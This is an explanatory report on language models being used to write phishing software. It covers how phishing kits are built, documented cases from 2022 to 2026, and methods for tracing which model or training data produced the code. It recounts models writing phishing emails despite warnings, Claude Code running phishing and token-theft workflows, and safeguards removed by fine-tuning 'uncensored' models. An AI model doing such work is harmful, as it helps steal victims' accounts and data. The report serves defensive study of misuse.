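# Phishing code written by language models: documented misuse, and how to trace where the capability came from

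## Phishing code, language models and three meanings of "origin"

Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords, payment details or access to their accounts by posing as someone they trust. Most phishing leads the victim to a web page. For a long time, programmers wrote the software behind these pages, and offenders who could not program bought or copied it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write such software from a description in everyday words, and both criminals and state-backed hackers have used them to do so.

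In June 2026 Google sued a network it calls the Outsider Enterprise and believes operates from China. It was the company's first lawsuit over the misuse of its Gemini model to scam American consumers. Google alleges that the network urged its customers to use Gemini and other AI tools to write web pages, which the customers then loaded into the network's phishing software (Washington Examiner, *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, 2026).

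The "origin" of phishing code written by a language model can mean the source of the ability, the way the offender got the model, or the particular model that wrote the code. It is easy to answer one of these questions when somebody asked another. Suppose a thief used a language model to write a fake bank page, and a woman typed her password into it. The thief had downloaded the model for free, after a stranger altered it so that it rarely refused requests. The company that first released the model had trained it partly on the answers of a rival's closed model. An investigator could correctly trace the page to the rival, the download site or the altered model, depending on which meaning of "origin" was intended.

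### The parts of a phishing operation

A phishing operation starts with a lure, a message such as an email, text or advert that brings the victim to the page. In a bank-fraud case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the lures were search-engine adverts imitating those of real banks. The adverts led to fake bank sites, where an embedded program collected the logins that visitors typed. The group kept the logins on a separate server with a web panel for working through them, then signed in to the real banks and emptied the accounts. The FBI has identified at least 19 victims and about $14.6 million in actual losses. Estonian police preserved data from the servers that hosted the pages and the stolen logins.

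The imitation page is usually the simplest part. Most phishing sites are little more than static copies of well-known login pages, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). An HTML file, which tells the browser how to lay out the page, supplies the logo and the boxes to fill in. A short program on the server stores what the visitor types or emails it to someone. A restaurant's booking form works the same way, but a phishing page sends the information to an attacker while the visitor believes it is going to the real site.

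Fake pages tend not to stay up for long, so offenders package the pieces for reuse in what is called a phishing kit. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022) describes the first kits as plain HTML pages with a little server code for logging or forwarding passwords. Their users needed only a web server and a batch of lures to send.

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examines the contents of 1,300 phishing kits collected between 2020 and 2023. It describes three main components. The first loads page templates, so that a single kit can imitate several companies. The second sends the stolen data to the offender, most often by email or through an automated Telegram account. The third inspects each visitor before showing the page, to turn away search engines, security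 companies and university researchers. About 46% of the kits blocked visitors by IP address, while 22% made no attempt at evasion.

Very little of this was original. The researchers found 126 kits with the same set of evasion files, down to the file names, and 276 whose server code had an identical structure. The largest family consisted of 17 kits aimed at banks, all of which used the same code to mail out stolen data. The sample stops in 2023, soon after code-writing chatbots became public, so it serves as a rough baseline for phishing software when people wrote nearly all of it. Phishing developers' copying also complicates tracing, because a page written by a model last week may sit inside a kit that people have been passing around for years.

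A password alone is often not enough to get into an account, because many banks and employers also require a one-time code sent to the user's phone. The code soon expires, so the offender has to use it almost immediately. Some phishing services therefore load the real website, relay the victim's password and code to it, and send its responses back to the victim, according to Krebs on Security. The Outsider kit relies on a live connection between the fake page and the operator's screen. The security firm Group-IB found that an operator can prompt the victim for a text-message code or PIN while the victim is still on the page, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. The operator can receive what the victim types even if the victim never submits the form. Live connections of this kind also have legitimate uses, such as customer-support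 chats and shared documents.

The offender uses a control panel behind the phishing page to watch victims arrive and sort the information they submit. These panels have become much more elaborate. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* contrasts the traditional kit, a folder of files, with a console that one criminal group uses for phishing by telephone. Okta, which sells login systems, found that the console has separate sections for researching targets, routing calls, copying brands and reviewing captured passwords. It also shows different tabs to staff with different roles and keeps an audit log.

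The last part is hosting, meaning the web addresses and servers that keep the pages online. Offenders can rent this along with all the other parts. LabHost, a subscription service that police shut down in April 2024, had about 10,000 users and offered them help with infrastructure, made-to-order pages, relays for one-time codes, text-message lures and management of stolen passwords, according to the FBI's *Phishing Domains Associated with LabHost PhaaS Platform Users* (2025). The FBI linked more than 42,000 web addresses to it. LabHost customers did not need to write any code, and Outsider's subscriptions start at $88 a week, so renting is a cheap alternative to using a language model.

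Only a few of these parts look criminal on their own. Code that hides a bank login page from security companies is hard to explain innocently, and so is a relay that collects other people's one-time codes. Web developers build the other parts every day: the form, the database, the dashboard and the live updates. So a model good enough to build a legitimate website can build most of a phishing kit, and many of the requests involved will look harmless. The allegations against Outsider fit this. According to the complaint, Outsider's tutorial videos show Gemini producing HTML for "gift redemption" pages, while the tools for logging keystrokes and harvesting passwords were part of Outsider's own software.

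### How a code-writing model is made and distributed

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities, risks and safeguards for policymakers, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the public internet, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to behave. Login forms and dashboards are common in public code, so a base model's training data will include many of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies as evidence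 that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, a step known as fine-tuning, and reward it for good answers. For code, the reward can depend on whether the program works, so coding skill can grow considerably at this stage. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to imitate a bank's login page may still be able to produce one, and in that case someone could remove the refusals without teaching it anything about web pages.

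Developers can also transfer skill from one model to another through distillation, in which they ask a strong "teacher" model questions and train a "student" model on the answers. Many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission generally breaks the competitor's terms of service.

How a finished model reaches its users determines who can monitor them. With a chatbot, people type into the company's own website or app. With an API, a connection for software, other programs send requests to the model, and a secret string called an API key identifies the customer to bill. Agent tools add software that lets the model run commands, edit files and work through many steps unaided. In all three cases, a closed model's weights stay on computers that its developer or a hosting partner controls. Every request passes through those computers,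 so the company can filter requests, keep records and close accounts.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on private hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards within it. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, often labelled "uncensored". The developer cannot recall the copies, and since one person may alter a model that another has already altered, it can be hard to say who is responsible for a version that does harm.

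### Ability, access and authorship

We can now trace the thief's page to its origins. Company A trained a large closed model. Company B pretrained a smaller one on public text and code, trained it further on answers from A's model, and published the weights. A hobbyist fine-tuned B's model to stop refusing requests and posted the altered copy. The thief downloaded that copy, ran it at home and asked it for a bank login page.

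The ability came partly from B's pretraining and partly from A's answers, but nobody could tell from the page how much each contributed. A login form is easy enough that B's model might have been able to write one before it was trained on A's answers. The hobbyist made the model willing and may have added no skill. Evidence about ability comes from experiments on models. Researchers can give the same coding task to the base model, the released model and the altered copy and see where the skill appears. They are also working on ways to infer a model's "heritage", meaning whether it is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another model.

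The thief got the model by downloading it, without ever dealing with A or B. Evidence of how someone got a model comes from account records, payments, stolen keys, download histories and files on seized computers. The method of access most directly affects what anyone can do next. If the thief had used a stolen API key for A's model, A could have cancelled the key. Because the thief has a copy on a private computer, A can do nothing and B can do very little.

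"Origin" can mean the model that wrote the page. Here that is the altered copy, even if its code looks like the work of A's model, as it well might after training on A's answers. Coding style and leftover comments are evidence of authorship, but the best evidence is records of the session that produced the code, if they survive. The model may have written only part of a kit, since a person may have edited its work or combined it with older files. A product's name is weak evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit whose sellers advertised a custom, self-hosted AI. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini.

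People go wrong when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. If an analyst notices the family resemblance and announces that criminals are abusing A's chatbot, the analyst is wrong about which service the thief used and which model wrote the code, but partly right about where the ability came from. If A then searches its records, finds no trace of the thief and declares that its technology played no part, that conclusion doesn't follow. The search was sound, but it could show only whether the thief used A's service.

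Much of the confusion arises because different observers see different evidence. A provider sees the requests made to its model. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, could explain in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) how a suspected Russian espionage group used AI to build and run its phishing platform, because the group was doing the work through Claude. A provider knows much less about what customers do with the code elsewhere, and in the invented case neither company would have seen any requests.

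A security firm generally sees finished code. For example, Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, worked out what a phishing panel called ARToken could do by reading the JavaScript that the panel's website sent to any browser. Such code is good evidence of what a product does, but it may not contain any sign of who or what wrote it. Google is unusual because it both runs a language model, Gemini, and analyzes phishing kits found on the open internet.

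A court may see both the prompts and the finished software. Google's complaint against Outsider includes screenshots of people prompting Gemini and describes the finished software, though this is one party's account and the defendants may dispute it. In the invented case, a court with the thief's computer in evidence might have the model file, the saved conversation and the page. That evidence could quickly settle access and authorship, but somebody would still have to run the experiments to learn how much of the ability came from A.

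## Documented cases from 2022 to 2026

The public record begins with a search that found no misuse. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model that OpenAI built by fine-tuning a GPT language model on public code. To assess how criminals might use it, the researchers talked to professional threat analysts and monitored online forums. Forum users were excited about automating programming, mostly with freely available models, but none mentioned using a language model to write malware.

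The researchers also tested Codex and found it good at boilerplate, which they defined as code that takes an experienced engineer little thought but slightly more work than copying and pasting. It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could supply parts for them. For example, it struggled with code for attacking databases but easily wrote a routine that encrypts every file in a folder, which is a component of ransomware. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex gave attackers no particular advantage over the tools they already had, but expected more powerful models to change that.

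*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* names phishing as something attackers might want help with, but its phishing test concerned the lure. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on code was no better than an ordinary language model at inventing a pretext. Testing whether it could write the phishing page would have been more informative, because a login form with a short program behind it closely fits the paper's definition of boilerplate.

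### ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within three weeks, researchers at the security company Check Point had used it to assemble an attack, which they described in *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022). Their rule was to write none of the attack code themselves. ChatGPT wrote an email that claimed to come from a web-hosting company. It also wrote a macro, a small program that runs inside an Excel file. Codex wrote the program that the macro would download, which gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. OpenAI's software displayed a warning that the email might break its content policy, but ChatGPT wrote it anyway.

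This was a demonstration by researchers who knew exactly what to ask for, and it had no victims. It did not include a phishing page, because the researchers sent their fictional target an attachment to avoid having to host one.

Criminals were experimenting by then too. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three posts from underground forums in the last days of 2022. In one, a user shared a program that he said ChatGPT had helped him write. It searched a computer for 12 common file types, such as Office documents and PDFs, and uploaded copies to a server. Check Point examined the code and confirmed that it was a basic but working file stealer. It sent the stolen files unencrypted, so others could have intercepted them.

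Another user, called USDoD, posted a script that could encrypt and decrypt files and said it was his first. When someone replied that the style looked like OpenAI's, USDoD agreed that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand". Check Point thought that somebody could turn the script into ransomware after fixing its errors. USDoD was not a programmer, but he was already well known on the forum for selling stolen databases and access to hacked companies. In the third post, a user explained how to use ChatGPT to build a market for illegal goods and shared code that looked up cryptocurrency prices.

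None of the three posts contained a phishing page, and Check Point reported no victims of the code. The closest link to phishing is that the person who posted the file stealer had earlier shared several scripts, including one for phishing passwords. The posts are good evidence that offenders were trying ChatGPT for code within a month of its release, but not that they were using it for phishing kits.

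The 2024 survey *Securing Large Language Models* summarises a 2023 study in which Roy and colleagues had ChatGPT build working phishing websites. The sites resembled those of well-known companies and used several of the methods that real phishing sites use to avoid detection. The researchers did not have to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety training) first.

### Arrests in Japan

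Some of the first criminal cases came from Japan. In May 2024, the Japanese security company Trend Micro published *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察*, which discussed a suspect whom the authorities had caught after he allegedly used generative AI to create ransomware. Trend Micro saw the case as a warning that AI could bring new people into cybercrime and make attacks more frequent.

On December 4, 2025, police in Osaka arrested a 17-year-old under Japan's law against unauthorised computer access. He had run malicious code that extracted the personal data of more than 7 million customers of Kaikatsu Club, the country's largest internet cafe chain, and said he wanted money for Pokémon cards. *2026: The Year of AI-Assisted Attacks*, an article from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, opens with the arrest.

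The Osaka and ransomware cases both involve criminals using AI to program, but neither is a phishing case. In Osaka, the code took a very large number of victims' data from the company, without anyone luring them to a fake page. The ransomware case involves a different kind of software. Counting these cases as phishing would overstate the documented record of phishing code written by language models.

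### OpenAI's cases of October 2025

By 2025 AI companies had become the main source of newly documented cases because they had begun to publish findings from their own records. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations within a month. The agent looked for ways into their networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and drafted ransom notes. It got in by scanning for vulnerable remote-access systems, so this is another case of credential theft without phishing.

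OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes three groups that wanted help with hacking, including two whose work involved phishing.

One of these groups used ChatGPT in Chinese. Its activity overlapped with earlier security company reports on two hacking groups, which Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. At least one ChatGPT account had been registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The operators were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organisations linked to critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought the pattern fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence.

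The operators asked ChatGPT for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. They usually wanted a short, polite note from an invented academic or conference organiser, then asked for changes in tone or for the name of a particular institution. They were careless about other details, and some of the emails had only implausible sample contact details in the signature.

Their code was for malware and the servers that control it, and OpenAI's examples include no fake login page. Details of the code matched a malicious program that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick, which suggests that the group was using ChatGPT to work on its main tool. OpenAI considered the operators competent but unsophisticated. They could discuss the details of encrypting their malware's traffic, but they protected that traffic with a single fixed key.

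They also asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a family of models from a Chinese company. They seem to have been exploring a system that would run whole campaigns rather than just polish emails, by reading websites, listing people to target and writing something likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm whether they built it or which model they would have used.

Volexity reached a similar conclusion about AI by studying the campaigns themselves, without the group's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, Volexity found strong evidence that the group used language models. The magazine describes five versions of GOVERSHELL, malware that let the attackers send commands to a victim's computer. Victims received it in an archive file alongside a harmless-looking program.

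The other phishing group used ChatGPT in Korean. Its requests were closer to ordinary phishing code, since they included imitations of reCAPTCHA, the box that asks visitors to prove they are human. The operators tried to make login pages more convincing, and they wrote and debugged scripts for extracting saved passwords and cookies from web browsers. They also drafted Korean emails posing as government bodies or financial companies, often about cryptocurrency. Each account tended to stick to one kind of task, and many were active in the same narrow periods, which looks more like an organised team than hobbyists.

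Some of this activity resembled a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security company Trellix had already described. The language, working hours and subjects fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them. The same people may well have run the ChatGPT accounts and the embassy campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the malicious programs in Trellix's report.

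In the last of the three cases, a Russian-speaking developer was working on remote-control software and programs that steal passwords. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, and the code it did supply also had legitimate uses. OpenAI closed the accounts in all three cases and found that its models had not given anyone a new offensive ability. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate page on the Chinese-language accounts, says the models helped those users make fewer language mistakes, write routine code faster and debug faster.

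### Bluekit and Outsider

In April 2026 the security company Varonis published *Meet Bluekit*, its research on a phishing kit with a built-in AI assistant. The researchers got into the kit and tried it. Bluekit's sellers advertised more than 40 website templates, and those that Varonis reviewed imitated services such as Gmail, Apple ID and GitHub. A customer could buy a web address, publish a fake page and read what victims typed from a single panel. The panel could also store the cookies that keep a victim logged in and show what the victim saw after signing in.

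The assistant's default model was an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The menu also listed GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and versions of DeepSeek, but these needed further set-up and Varonis could not use them. Varonis asked the default model to plan a campaign against the security chief of an invented company, with a polished email, a QR code and a fake Microsoft 365 login page.

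They expected a nearly finished product but got an outline with a sensible structure, blanks where the links and QR code should have been, and wording that needed work. A customer would probably have done better with the ready-made templates. Varonis does not say who or what wrote the templates, so Bluekit should be classed as a case of offenders selling access to a model alongside a phishing kit, not as an AI-written kit.

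Varonis had hoped to catch Bluekit in a live campaign but described none. SecurityWeek's *New Bluekit Phishing Kit Features AI Assistant* reported that the kit was still under development. OECD's *AI-Powered Phishing Kits Like Bluekit Drive Surge in Sophisticated Attacks*, an incident database entry with AI-generated text, classifies Bluekit as having directly caused harm, even though the original research identifies no victims.

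Outsider, the phishing service that Google sued in June 2026, had many victims, but it is hard to tell how many of them saw a page that an AI had written. The case went to a federal court in Manhattan. On June 12 a judge approved Google's emergency request to block the operation, according to ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI* (2026). The FBI, Google and Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, also acted against the service's infrastructure. ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026) says that the service may have been linked to the theft of more than 3.8 million payment-card records. KOCPC's *FBI and Google team up to dismantle China’s AI phishing criminal group* (2026) gives figures of 3.87 million cards and $1.9 billion in losses.

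These totals are for the whole service. Outsider also supplied its customers with more than 290 ready-made templates, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*, so a customer could steal card numbers without using Gemini. ChatAI reports that Gemini helped scammers create more than a million fraudulent websites, but Paubox's *Google sues Chinese smishing ring using Gemini AI for phishing pages* lists 9,000 fake websites and 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses separately, all tied to Outsider between November 2025 and April 2026. One site can have many addresses, and a page's connection to Outsider does not show that Gemini wrote it.

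The strongest evidence about Gemini is still the tutorial videos and screenshots in Google's complaint. A court issuing an emergency order does not test that evidence as it would at trial, and the order does not establish how much of the $1.9 billion depended on Gemini.

### Anthropic's cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the clearest case so far of a model helping to build a phishing system that was then used to steal something. The company calls the group behind it GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed hacking operation. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

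Its main method of gaining access was device-code phishing, which does not need a fake login page. To sign in on a device that is awkward to type on, such as a television, the owner normally reads a short code from the screen and enters it on the service's real website using a phone or computer. In the phishing version, the attacker starts the sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code. For a Microsoft account, for example, the victim enters it on a genuine Microsoft page and may also complete the usual security check. Microsoft then gives the attacker's device a token that opens the account without a password.

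The security company Huntress saw 1,380% more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026).

An attacker who uses this method against many people needs software to track the sign-ins and tokens. GTG-20006 did this with a framework called Embassy Kit, part of a larger platform for spying on cloud email. Anthropic found that the group had used this AI-built platform to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.

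Besides having Claude write the software, the group used it in automated workflows that researched and registered web addresses, prepared the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Scheduled jobs automatically renewed the stolen tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage. The human operators intervened mostly to revise the written instructions that guided Claude Code. They also chose the targets and reviewed the results.

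Anthropic connects the eight organisations to the device-code phishing platform, but the group also stole a great deal by other means. For instance, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority after stealing credentials to a remote-access system. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to its own servers.

Another case in the same report, GTG-34007, involved a more conventional phishing page. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. A provincial unit based in Qom used Claude to develop software, including a page for phishing people's national ID details, a tool that matched phone numbers to identities, and a browser extension disguised as a prayer-time guide that collected the identities of social media users.

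Both units fed a central system in which each person's file could hold a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The phishing served surveillance, so the information was valuable even if nobody used it to log in. Anthropic says that other operators used the unit's tools to profile Iranians, but it does not say how many people entered their details on the phishing page. The other unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That figure covers all of that organisation's surveillance, so it cannot be used as a count of the page's victims.

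Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software. The report also describes GTG-30006, another Iranian operator who built fake login pages with Claude, and several groups that used stolen API keys to run their attacks.

### How good the evidence is

The table leaves out the researchers' demonstrations and cases unrelated to phishing, except for the forum posts, which are the start of the record.

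| Case | Evidence that offenders used a model | Evidence of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, 2022–23 | Posters' own statements; Check Point Research examined code | None reported |
| Chinese-language accounts, 2025 | OpenAI's records; shared email address; Volexity's analysis of the campaigns | None reported by OpenAI |
| Korean-language accounts, 2025 | OpenAI's records; partial overlap with Trellix's findings | None reported by OpenAI |
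| Bluekit, 2026 | Varonis' test of the built-in assistant | None reported |
| Outsider, 2026 | Videos and screenshots in Google's complaint | About 3.8 million card records across the service |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | Anthropic's records | Mail from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-34007, 2026 | Anthropic's records | Tools in use, but no count for the phishing page |

Providers' records are the best evidence of authorship, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account of them. The records are also poor evidence of what happened to victims, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT for tasks that included updating a fake dating site. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day.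 OpenAI could not verify either claim because it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed.

Infrastructure matches help to connect an account with an attack. In the Chinese-language case, a shared email address links a ChatGPT customer to phishing messages that people outside OpenAI had seen, although it does not show which of the group's files ChatGPT wrote. For GTG-20006, Microsoft had published its own research on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026. That research makes Anthropic's account of the wider operation more credible but does not confirm the eight email thefts.

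Inference from style is weaker. The forum user who thought USDoD's script looked like OpenAI's work was right, but we know this only because USDoD admitted it. Google's analysis of COINBAIT, a phishing kit aimed at cryptocurrency users, also relies on signs left in the code. Bansal's *Russian GreyVibe Group Weaponises ChatGPT and Gemini for Cyberespionage* reports that researchers at the security company WithSecure found traces of AI in images from a campaign by GreyVibe, a probably Russian group that targeted Ukraine. The article also attributes the malware partly to AI, but traces in the images are much weaker evidence for that.

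A vendor's unsupported claim deserves the least weight, whether the vendor sells phishing kits or protection against them. Bluekit's menu lists the models its developer chose to advertise. Varonis' test provides evidence for only one of them, and the developer's claims about the others remain unsupported.

In the better-documented cases, someone observed the model being used, and the operation also left some trace outside the conversation, such as an email address, a live service or stolen mail. The people involved generally had targets and a plan before they turned to AI. They mostly used hosted models, though this may reflect where investigators can look more than what offenders prefer.

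Two of the six phishing cases from 2025 and 2026 in the table, Outsider and GTG-20006, include evidence of stolen credentials or data. GTG-20006 is the only one in which the public account traces every step from a model helping to build the phishing platform to particular organisations losing their mail through it. The evidence in the other four cases shows preparation, attempted phishing or a working product, but any of them may have had victims whom the investigators could not see. OpenAI, for example, could not follow the Chinese-language group's plans for automation past the point where they involved DeepSeek.

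## What models learn about phishing code in training

Most of the offenders in these cases used ordinary commercial models. GTG-20006 built its phishing platform with Claude, and the Korean-language accounts worked on their login pages with ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that either group altered a model first, so the models could probably already write such code when the companies released them.

Most of a phishing kit is ordinary web development, and a good copy of a bank's login page may differ from the original only in where the form sends the password. A model trained on enough real websites would therefore have nearly everything it needed to write a fake one, even if its training data contained no phishing pages.

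### Web code and scam material in the training data

Companies with closed models seldom publish their training data, so open projects give the best view of what a code corpus contains. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of code-writing models and the code used to train them. The team took the latest version of public GitHub projects from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit, then removed duplicates and low-quality files. The largest model's training data included 1.9 terabytes of code in 32 popular languages, spread over 528 million files.

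About a quarter of this was in the four main web languages: 200 gigabytes of JavaScript, 184 of PHP (which often runs on servers and handles submitted forms), 99 of HTML and 8 of CSS, which controls a page's appearance. The HTML came to about 2,400 gigabytes before the researchers dropped files in which visible text was under 100 characters or made up less than a fifth of the code. That rule probably removed many bare login pages, which have a lot of markup and few words. But login forms also appear in JavaScript and PHP files, and the training data included programming textbooks, web developers' manuals and 11 million questions from the help site Stack Overflow.

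The team also scanned the code with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and removed 59,442 files out of 654 million, or 0.009%. The flagged files included 11,336 in HTML and 10,210 in JavaScript. The most common match, with 11,876 hits, was a signature for bad Visual Basic scripts. Two of the ten most common signatures were for spam, and none of the ten names mentioned phishing.

This is a poor count of phishing code, though, because antivirus programs mostly look for files that resemble known threats, and a phishing page need not do anything to the computer that opens it. A script that emails stolen passwords to a criminal can look very much like one that emails a customer's question to a shop. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on the first models in the family, reports an earlier scan with the same weakness. A detection tool marked 654 files in the corpus as unsafe, but the paper warns that malicious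 code may have gone undetected.

There is more direct evidence of criminal material in the code that finished models write. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The script sent his wallet's private key to a fake trading service, and someone stole about $2,500 within 30 minutes of him running it. The scammers had posted documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

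In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was an isolated case. They started with two databases of scam addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries, and found 28,570 pages they could still read. Language models turned the text of these pages into ordinary programming requests. Four models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote the programs, and three detection services checked every web address in them. The experiment used more than 265,000 requests, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one service flagged.

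The researchers then tested seven models released in 2025 on 1,377 requests that had led all four earlier models to produce malicious addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, producing malicious addresses for 12.9% of the requests, and a DeepSeek model had the highest, at 47.3%. The researchers chose these requests because they had caused trouble, so the rates don't apply to everyday programming. Gemini's rate was also low in large part because content filters blocked 40% of the requests. Excluding the quarter of requests that named a scam site changes the range only slightly, to between 13.8% and 48.8%.

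Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned the scam addresses in training. That is likely, although a model might have made up some plausible addresses that scammers had already registered. In either case, the person at risk is the programmer who runs the code. *Scam2Prompt* is good evidence that scam material gets into training data, but it only weakly supports the claim that models learned phishing from it, because reproducing a fake service's address is different from building a fake page.

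### Searching the corpus for matching text

The most obvious way to trace a piece of code to training data is to search the data for the same text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

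The system works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words. For a typical answer of about 460 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

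This takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because the researchers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. The software can then go straight to where a phrase would be, without reading trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace would help little in tracing a phishing page. Its matches cannot run past the end of a line, so it would compare code one line at a time, and a line that creates a password box appears on many websites. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as a cause of the output. The model might have written the same line even if the matching document had not been in the corpus.

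Exact matching also fails when a model renames variables, as it often does to suit the user's project. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines a model trained to find code with a similar structure with Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing strips out comments and spacing, converts short overlapping pieces of code into numbers and keeps a selection as a fingerprint. In a test on 100,000 snippets from The Stack v2 with some names replaced, the combination ranked the true source up to 5.4% better than Winnowing alone when given at least 60 tokens.

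The test fragments came from known files, so each had a correct answer, but code from a language model may not have one. Gurioli and colleagues left out code that does the same job with different statements, because it may generalise from many sources and have no single original. A login page written on request will often be code of this kind.

### Influence functions

A training document can shape a model's output even if the two share no text. Influence functions estimate this effect by approximating how the output would change if the document had been given slightly more weight in training.

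During training, an algorithm looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. Suppose that one document, *z*, counts for slightly more than before. The best weights then shift slightly, and calculus gives the direction and rate of the shift as −H⁻¹∇L(*z*). To find out what the shift does to some output *q*, such as a login page, multiply it by the rate at which the loss on *q* changes with the weights:

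**−∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)**

- **L(*q*)** and **L(*z*)** are the model's losses on the output and on the training document. A lower loss on *q* means that the model is more likely to write it.
- **∇**, the gradient, is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- **ᵀ** turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication ends in a single number.
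- **H**, the Hessian, is a square table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change, with one row and one column for every weight.
- **H⁻¹** is its inverse. It allows a large shift in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and a small one where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the training data holds the weights in place there.

In an imaginary model with a single weight, if the gradient is 2 for *q* and 3 for *z*, and H is 6, the score is −2 × 1/6 × 3 = −1. The minus sign means that more of *z* lowers the loss on *q* and so makes *q* more likely, though some papers reverse the sign. One extra copy of *z* in a corpus of a million documents would lower the loss on *q* by about a millionth.

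Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, but for a language model H is too large to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it by treating each layer of the network separately and building that layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters (weights) and found that influence was usually spread over many passages. In larger models, the most influential passages shared less of the output's wording and more of its meaning.

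Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, come closer to the question of how a model learns to program. They scored five million training documents for their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 maths problems. The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, but almost never contained the answers to the maths problems. For maths, the same documents tended to help with every problem of a given type, often by showing how to do the calculation in a formula or in code.

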